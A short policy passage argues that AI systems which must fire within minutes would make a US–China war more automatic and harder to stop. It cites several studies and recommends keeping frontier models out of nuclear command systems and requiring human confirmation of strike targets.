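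Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola conclude in *War with China* that leaders need ways to contain and stop the fighting, and that the United States should make a severe war less automatic. An AI network that must fire within minutes to be useful would tend to make such a war more automatic and harder to stop. Its designers could build in ways to pause it, but a commander who expected a large attack might be afraid to use them.

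*Machine Failing* (2024) suggests that an accident at sea could be one of the most likely causes of a conflict between the United States and China, and notes that navies already rely on navigation software. A software fault that seems minor during exercises near Hawaii could therefore cause an accident that starts a war in the Taiwan Strait.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that the world avoided a nuclear catastrophe partly because engineers kept the software in critical nuclear command systems simple and used conservative methods. Frontier models are about as complex as software gets, so armed forces should keep them out of those systems altogether. For conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland, commanders could require a person to confirm each target from a source the model did not supply. That would take some time, but it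 need not slow the defence against ships already crossing the strait.
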